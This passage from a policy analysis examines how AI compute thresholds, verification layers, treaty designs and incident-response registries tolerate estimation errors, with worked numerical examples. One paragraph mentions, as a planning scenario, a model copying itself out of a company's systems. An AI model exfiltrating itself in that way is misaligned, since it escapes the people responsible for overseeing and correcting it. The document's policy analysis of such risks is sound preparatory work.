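Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection on one study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable, because a program that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. They acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

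False alarms also limit detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records also pick up cryptocurrency mines, which draw the same steady power as AI data centres, and the US government has identified 137 US mines. If 10 of 30,000 candidate buildings are hidden AI sites, a method that flags 90 percent of the hidden sites and 1 percent of the others will flag nine hidden sites and about 300 others. Inspectors who visit every flagged building will then find nothing in about 97 percent of them.

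Authorities can also require owners to register their sites, but this rule too has to state which sites count. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found a gap in registration rules based only on each site's computing power and proposed a limit on memory as well.

### Several checks at once

Since every method misses something, Baker and colleagues propose using six, which they call layers:

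- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They describe these layers as "largely independent" and argue that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. They rely on a literature review and 18 expert interviews because engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. They expect that violators could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

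Combining checks catches far more violations if the checks fail independently. In a hypothetical case, six independent checks each find 40 percent of violations, so the chance that all of them miss a given violation is 0.6^6, or 4.7 percent. If each finds only 35 percent, the chance rises to 7.5 percent. But if each finds 40 percent and all six miss the same violations, 60 percent go unnoticed, as with a single check.

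Real checks will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let c be the share of violations for which the six checks succeed or fail together, and assume that they are independent for the rest. The share they miss is then

0.6 × c + 0.047 × (1 − c).

When c is 5 percent, the checks miss 7.4 percent of violations, so this small amount of dependence raises the miss rate about as much as making every check five points less accurate would. When c is 20 percent, they miss 15.7 percent. An authority that can make only one improvement should therefore usually add a check that fails for different reasons rather than make the existing checks a few points more accurate.

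Methods that look for hidden sites from outside share a weakness, which is that small sites are harder to detect. Satellites look for cooling equipment and utilities look for electricity use, and a smaller site has less of both. Suppose that four such methods each find 90 percent of large sites and 5 percent of small ones, and that half of all hidden sites are small. Together, the four methods miss 41 percent of sites, almost all of them small. Each method finds 47.5 percent of sites on average, so treating the methods as independent across all sites would give a miss rate of only 7.6 percent (0.525^4).

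The six layers may also provide less redundancy against hidden sites than their number suggests. A sensor in a declared data centre cannot measure chips elsewhere, so the search for a hidden site would probably depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Three independent checks that each find 40 percent of violations would together miss 22 percent. But whistleblowing and interviews are not fully independent, because according to Baker and colleagues, both depend on how the people involved in a violation behave.

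A government could disable several layers at once by expelling the inspectors, but other countries would notice. Baker and colleagues point out that those countries could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as they can under nuclear non-proliferation rules. An unnoticed failure is more dangerous. If the chips and the devices that monitor them shared a flawed security component, for example, two or three layers could stop working while inspectors still believed they had six. Testing each layer separately might not reveal this, so a red team would need to attack them together.

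## Designing a regime that tolerates error

Drafters who cannot reduce their uncertainty can still write rules that tolerate some error. They can leave a wider margin, review the threshold more often, use several triggers, or prepare for the rule to fail. Each choice protects against particular errors but has drawbacks, and some of the choices conflict.

### Margins and review periods

Lowering the threshold and reviewing it more often both raise the robustness radius, the largest error in all estimates at once that a regime survives. Solving the earlier condition for h gives

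h = (C/(u × T × g^R))^(1/(R + 2)) − 1,

where R is the number of years between reviews. In the worked example, where C/(u × T) is 10 and g is 3, reviews every two years gave 2.7 percent. Yearly reviews give (10/3)^(1/3) − 1, or 49 percent. Keeping the two-year interval and setting T ten times lower gives (100/9)^(1/4) − 1, or 83 percent. These figures divide C by 1 + h. If an error of h means that C is h percent lower than assumed, the two changes give 41 and 62 percent instead.

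The table also shows the share of combinations of C, g and u that fail. One column uses the ranges from the sensitivity analysis, and the other widens the range of g to 2–50, as recent estimates suggest.

| Threshold and review | Radius | Combinations that fail, g from 2 to 4.5 | Combinations that fail, g from 2 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, every two years | 2.7% | 46% | 85% |
| 10^26 FLOP, every year | 49% | 7% | 50% |
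| 10^25 FLOP, every two years | 83% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 10^25 FLOP, every year | 222% | 0% | 2.5% |

The lower threshold looks far safer than yearly reviews under the narrow range, but the two are equally good under the wide range, because each tolerates an efficiency rate of up to 10 when the other estimates are right. A legislature that takes the high estimates of g seriously would have to adopt both measures.

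The lower threshold, 10^25, protects better against errors in C and u, and against sudden improvements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold. If an equally large improvement arrived just after a review, the 10^26 threshold would work for less than four months and the 10^25 threshold for about 2.4 years.

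The drawback of a lower threshold is that it covers more models. In Kumar and Manning's projection for the end of 2026, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers about three times as many as one of 10^26. Yearly reviews only postpone this increase, because the legislature has to divide the threshold by three each year to restore a tenfold margin, which brings it down to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. But reviews do allow the legislature to stop lowering the threshold if progress is slower than it feared.

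### A ban set without knowing the dangerous level

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty with some of the widest margins in the literature. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

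MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers can predict a model's loss from its training compute, but only for fixed algorithms and data, and loss is a poor guide to what the model can do in practice. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. MIRI therefore set the ban's threshold below the training compute of models close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

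The treaty's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a 16-GPU cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

One obvious objection is that the ban would forbid much harmless work. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI does not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It concedes that a threshold set too low would give up a huge amount of value. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but these would not cover better general-purpose models. The case for the ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks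 the chance is a thousand times smaller, or that superintelligence needs far more compute than today's largest runs, has good reason to prefer a higher limit.

The margin may also be smaller than it looks, because the delay before the ban begins could use it up. MIRI expects the agreement to take effect one or two years after the proposal. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years matches a run of 9 × 10^24 at the start. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it matches a run of 10^26, which exceeds the training compute of almost every model in 2025.

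Once in force, the treaty would restrict research on better algorithms and allow only approved techniques in monitored training runs, in order to control the efficiency rate instead of just estimating it. In the worked example, reducing g from 3 to 1.2 would extend the life of the threshold from 2.1 to 12.6 years, a larger gain than lowering the threshold tenfold would achieve. However, Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and governments would have to check what thousands or tens of thousands of specialists were working on.

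### Thresholds that move

A legislature can also write a rule that moves the threshold automatically, but it has to decide what the threshold should follow. A threshold tied to the largest training run rises over time, while one tied to the compute needed for a feared capability falls as algorithms improve.

The table compares the rising and falling thresholds using invented figures. The largest run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, and this amount grows fourfold a year. The capability needs 10^27 FLOP today, and this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The rising threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, and the falling threshold is a tenth of the compute the capability needs. The model counts come from the earlier formula, n = ln(M/T)/s, with a share s of 0.16.

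| Years from now | Capability needs (FLOP) | Rising threshold (FLOP) | New models a year above it | Falling threshold (FLOP) | New models a year above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 | 14 | 10^26 | 7 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 14 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 14 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 38 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 14 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 53 |

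The rising threshold keeps the workload constant, but by the second year a developer can build a model that has the feared capability and still falls below the threshold. By the same formula, about nine new models that year would be large enough to have the capability but too small to be covered. The falling threshold covers all of these, but its workload grows by 15 or 16 models every year.

No single threshold can meet both aims for long. To keep the count at n or below, the threshold must be at least M/e^(ns). To cover the capability, it must be no higher than what the capability needs. In the example, that requirement falls twelvefold a year relative to the largest run, so the two conditions eventually conflict, however large n is. For an office that can handle 14 new models a year, the conflict begins after 1.4 years. Doubling the office's capacity delays it by only 11 months.

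A rising threshold would still often catch the first model with a new capability, but not the later models that match it with less compute. A falling threshold can catch those later models, but it eventually covers ordinary hardware. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^22, which 16 H100s can perform in a week, in about eight years if efficiency triples each year and in four years if it grows tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

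Using both thresholds eases the conflict. The regime could require a short registration for every model above the falling threshold, and full duties only for those above the rising one. In the second year, 14 models would be subject to full duties and 24 to registration only. If a registration takes a tenth as much work as a full review, the total work is equivalent to about 16 full reviews, compared with 38 if every model were fully reviewed. But registration would only produce a list of models unless it included something that could reveal a dangerous one, such as the results of a few standard tests.

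### More than one trigger

A law can use triggers besides training compute, and how it combines them matters as much as what they measure. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, either of two conditions is enough. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if technical evaluations, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that the first condition holds.

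Suppose that two triggers each catch 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, independently. If either trigger is enough, the law covers 99 percent of dangerous models and 36 percent of harmless ones. If the law requires both, it covers 81 percent of dangerous models and 4 percent of harmless ones. Joining triggers with "or" therefore protects against a threshold that is too high, and "and" protects against one that is too low. The provider's right to rebut the presumption reduces the drawbacks of the EU's choice. Under the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can also ask for a reassessment.

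Capability tests protect against errors in the assumed link between compute and danger, but they come after training, when MIRI fears it may be too late to contain the model. Designation by an authority can address dangers that nobody foresaw. However, the authority has to hear of the model first, and a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will be designated.

A proposal debated in 2025 would regulate companies instead of models. It would apply to developers above a certain size, measured for instance by yearly spending on AI research, and its duties would cover all of a company's AI work. This would address several weaknesses of a compute threshold, because spending on failed experiments, internal use and inference would all count. A company that distilled a large model into a small one, or merged several small ones, would remain covered. Auditors also already check company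 accounts, while there is no established method for auditing training compute.

The main objection is that small companies can be dangerous too, for example by modifying a powerful model that someone else has published. Spending thresholds also become outdated as efficiency gains make a given capability cheaper to build. Companies might split themselves up to stay below the threshold, although a law can prevent this by combining affiliates' spending, as SB 53 does with their revenue.

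Adding triggers helps little if they share a flaw, as with the overlapping checks in the search for hidden chips. Training compute, spending and revenue all measure scale. Suppose a tenth of dangerous models come from small, efficient developers. The three triggers would miss that tenth, however well they work on large companies, and a fourth measure of scale would miss it too. Adding a capability test that caught only half of the small developers' models would cut the misses to about 5 percent of all dangerous models.

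### Who can change the threshold

A review improves robustness only if somebody can act on it. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure made under powers granted by the legislature. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary", in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can revoke the power or block an individual act. *Article 97* gives them three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

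The length of the objection period matters because the old threshold stays in force until the period ends. In the worked example, yearly reviews give a radius of 49 percent if each change takes effect at once. A three-month delay reduces this to 33 percent, and a six-month delay to 21 percent.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The Legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them, and the act sets no deadline for this. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, might have gone further. Amendments described in a California Assembly analysis would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027.

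MIRI's treaty would allow the fastest changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. This would prevent one official from rewriting the treaty, but either country could veto a change and restore a threshold that had become dangerous.

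The European Commission has the legal power to change the threshold but has not used it so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The version of the Act in force since July still has the original figure.

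Part of the problem may be disagreement about which way thresholds should move. Under the Act, they should "reflect the state of the art", which could mean raising them as the largest runs grow or lowering them as algorithms improve. SB 53 is clearer, since its text in AGORA directs the department to define frontier models so that the term applies to models "at the frontier" of AI development. That points towards a rising threshold, even though the law acknowledges that models behind the frontier may become dangerous.

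Another way to deal with delay is to change what happens if nobody acts. A statute could divide its threshold by three every year unless the authority decides otherwise. Inaction would then lead to too many reports, whereas today it leads to missed models. But companies would have to pay for the extra reporting if the authority failed to stop the reduction in time, and a wrong rate written into the law would be harder to correct than a wrong decision at a single review.

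### Signposts and actions agreed in advance

Adaptive planning prepares revisions before anyone knows whether they will be needed. The drafters choose signposts, which are measurable signs that an assumption is failing, and agree on what the authority will do if one reaches a set level. For example, the authority could track the smallest amount of training compute with which any model reaches a fixed test score. If that amount fell more than fivefold in a year, the threshold would drop tenfold three months later. The legislature would debate this rule when it passed the law, rather than arguing about the evidence when time was short.

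*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes why organizations resist fixed triggers and signposts. Fixed triggers limit managers' discretion and expose trade-offs that companies would prefer to leave vague. If the triggers are badly calibrated, false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms allow harm to build up. Signposts also need permanent staff and data collection, without which monitoring turns into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

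Requiring signposts to agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose an authority watches five independent signposts, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year. If one alarm is enough to lower the threshold, the authority has a 41 percent chance each year of lowering it without good reason. If two must agree, the chance is only 8 percent. If each signpost has a 70 percent chance of picking up a real change, the stricter rule still detects it 97 percent of the time. Real signposts would not be fully independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

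Automatic changes also make it harder for developers to plan. A developer may spend months preparing for a training run and then face new duties. SB 53 addresses this by directing the Department of Technology to favour definitions that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. A legislature could exempt runs that have already begun, but if those runs last four months, the old threshold effectively applies for four months longer. In the worked example with yearly reviews, that exemption would lower the radius from 49 to 29 percent. Announcing the signposts and their current values every month would give developers some warning without extending the old rule.

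### Limits measured in time

Instead of limiting training compute directly, a regime could aim to keep the breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability, longer than other countries need to respond. Similarly, the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran were meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

For AI, the breakout time depends on chips and algorithms. Let K be the number of years that the violator's chips would need to train the dangerous model with today's methods. The violator can start at once, or wait w years for better algorithms and then train for K/g^w years. If K × ln(g) is greater than one, waiting pays, and the shortest total time is

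t = (1 + ln(K × ln(g)))/ln(g).

Suppose again that the model needs 10^27 FLOP today. At the speed used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish in about nine and a half months, and waiting would not help. With 10,000, K is 7.9 years, but if g is 3 the violator could wait for two years, train for 11 months and finish after 2.9 years. With 1,000, K is 79 years, but the breakout time is only five years. Each tenfold reduction in chips therefore adds about two years to the breakout time. If research stopped completely, each tenfold reduction would instead multiply the breakout time by ten, which helps to explain why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as chips.

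A time limit can include slack for errors. If governments need one year to respond, a planned breakout time of three years leaves enough time even if the true figure is only a third of that. But planners still need to estimate C and g. With 10,000 chips, an efficiency rate of 10 instead of 3 would shorten the breakout time from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but progress could accelerate if AI systems took over more of the research.

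Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout may be too quick under their treaty, because it leaves existing chips in use. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose the more permissive approach to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement.

### How an agreement ends

Limits can also fail by lasting too long or ending too early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and it should end. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

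Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by whether they track the real risk, whether countries can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether they have precedents. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks risk poorly, and developers could use the remaining time to prepare for a race. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks risk better, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

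Finke therefore recommends a compute limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. This avoids having to define safety today. The weakness is that an extension also requires agreement, so the limit could end while the parties were still arguing about whether AI was safe. A clause that kept the old limit until the parties accepted new conditions would prevent this, but it would let one country block relaxation indefinitely.

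A country could also withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, which leaves no margin. If an outsider built one in three months, a party that gave notice when construction began would remain bound for a month after the outsider had finished. Finke notes that construction could become faster, particularly if the limit covered smaller data centres. A shorter notice period would protect against faster construction, but it would give the other parties less time to respond to a withdrawal.

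Finke would raise the limit in steps instead of removing it at once. If each step tripled the permitted compute, and the authorities studied the resulting models before the next step, the limit would exceed an unknown danger level by at most a factor of three. Improvements in algorithms would add to the overshoot.

### When prevention fails

All of these choices try to keep a dangerous model from escaping the rules. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies also concentrate on prevention and neglect what organizations should do together after prevention fails. Even very reliable prevention leaves a substantial risk when there are many models. If 50 models a year each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 39 percent.

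SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A developer that discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act does not say what that authority, other developers or companies that rent out computing power should do next, so they might have to work this out during the emergency.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would check the plans against each other for gaps. For example, a developer might expect a cloud company to shut down certain servers, while the cloud company planned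 to wait for a court order. Organizations could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

The proposal draws on existing institutions such as the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks within fixed times, and the nuclear industry's common scale for describing accidents. Mengesha also cites experimental games about climate change, in which players stopped cooperating when they didn't know how much warming would cause a catastrophe. Companies and governments are similarly uncertain about how much compute is dangerous. Knowing how others would respond might make cooperation easier, but nobody has tried the registry, so its benefits for AI are conjecture.

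Unlike a margin, a response plan can be useful even when drafters have badly misjudged C or g. But organizations must pay for staff and equipment they may never use, while the benefits go mostly to others. Mengesha accepts that some would file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that having a plan could create false confidence. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. A basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a single country or a group of companies could start one without waiting for a treaty.

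### Testing a draft rule

For a rule as simple as a compute threshold, drafters can run most of the following test in a spreadsheet. They should do this before they settle on a number, while the design is still easy to change.

1. State the standard as a number. For example, the threshold must cover every model with the feared capability until the next revision takes effect, and the authority must be able to handle the reports.
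2. List the quantities on which this depends, with a range and a source for each. Ask people who did not draft the rule to look for missing ones and for ways to evade it.
3. Measure the full time between revisions, including consultations, objection periods and exemptions for training runs already under way.
4. Calculate the radius at the best estimates, and again at other estimates that serious researchers defend. For the efficiency rate, that currently means trying at least 3, 10 and 20.
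5. Vary all the quantities together across their ranges, including combinations in which harmful errors occur at the same time. Describe the conditions under which the rule fails.
6. Change one design choice, such as the threshold, the review period or the way triggers combine, and repeat the calculations. Record how many harmless models the new version covers as well as how often it fails.
7. For each remaining kind of failure, choose a signpost, an action and someone responsible for it. Where no signpost would give enough warning, prepare a response plan.
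8. Publish the ranges and calculations with the draft, so that critics can replace the estimates they dispute, and repeat the test at every review.
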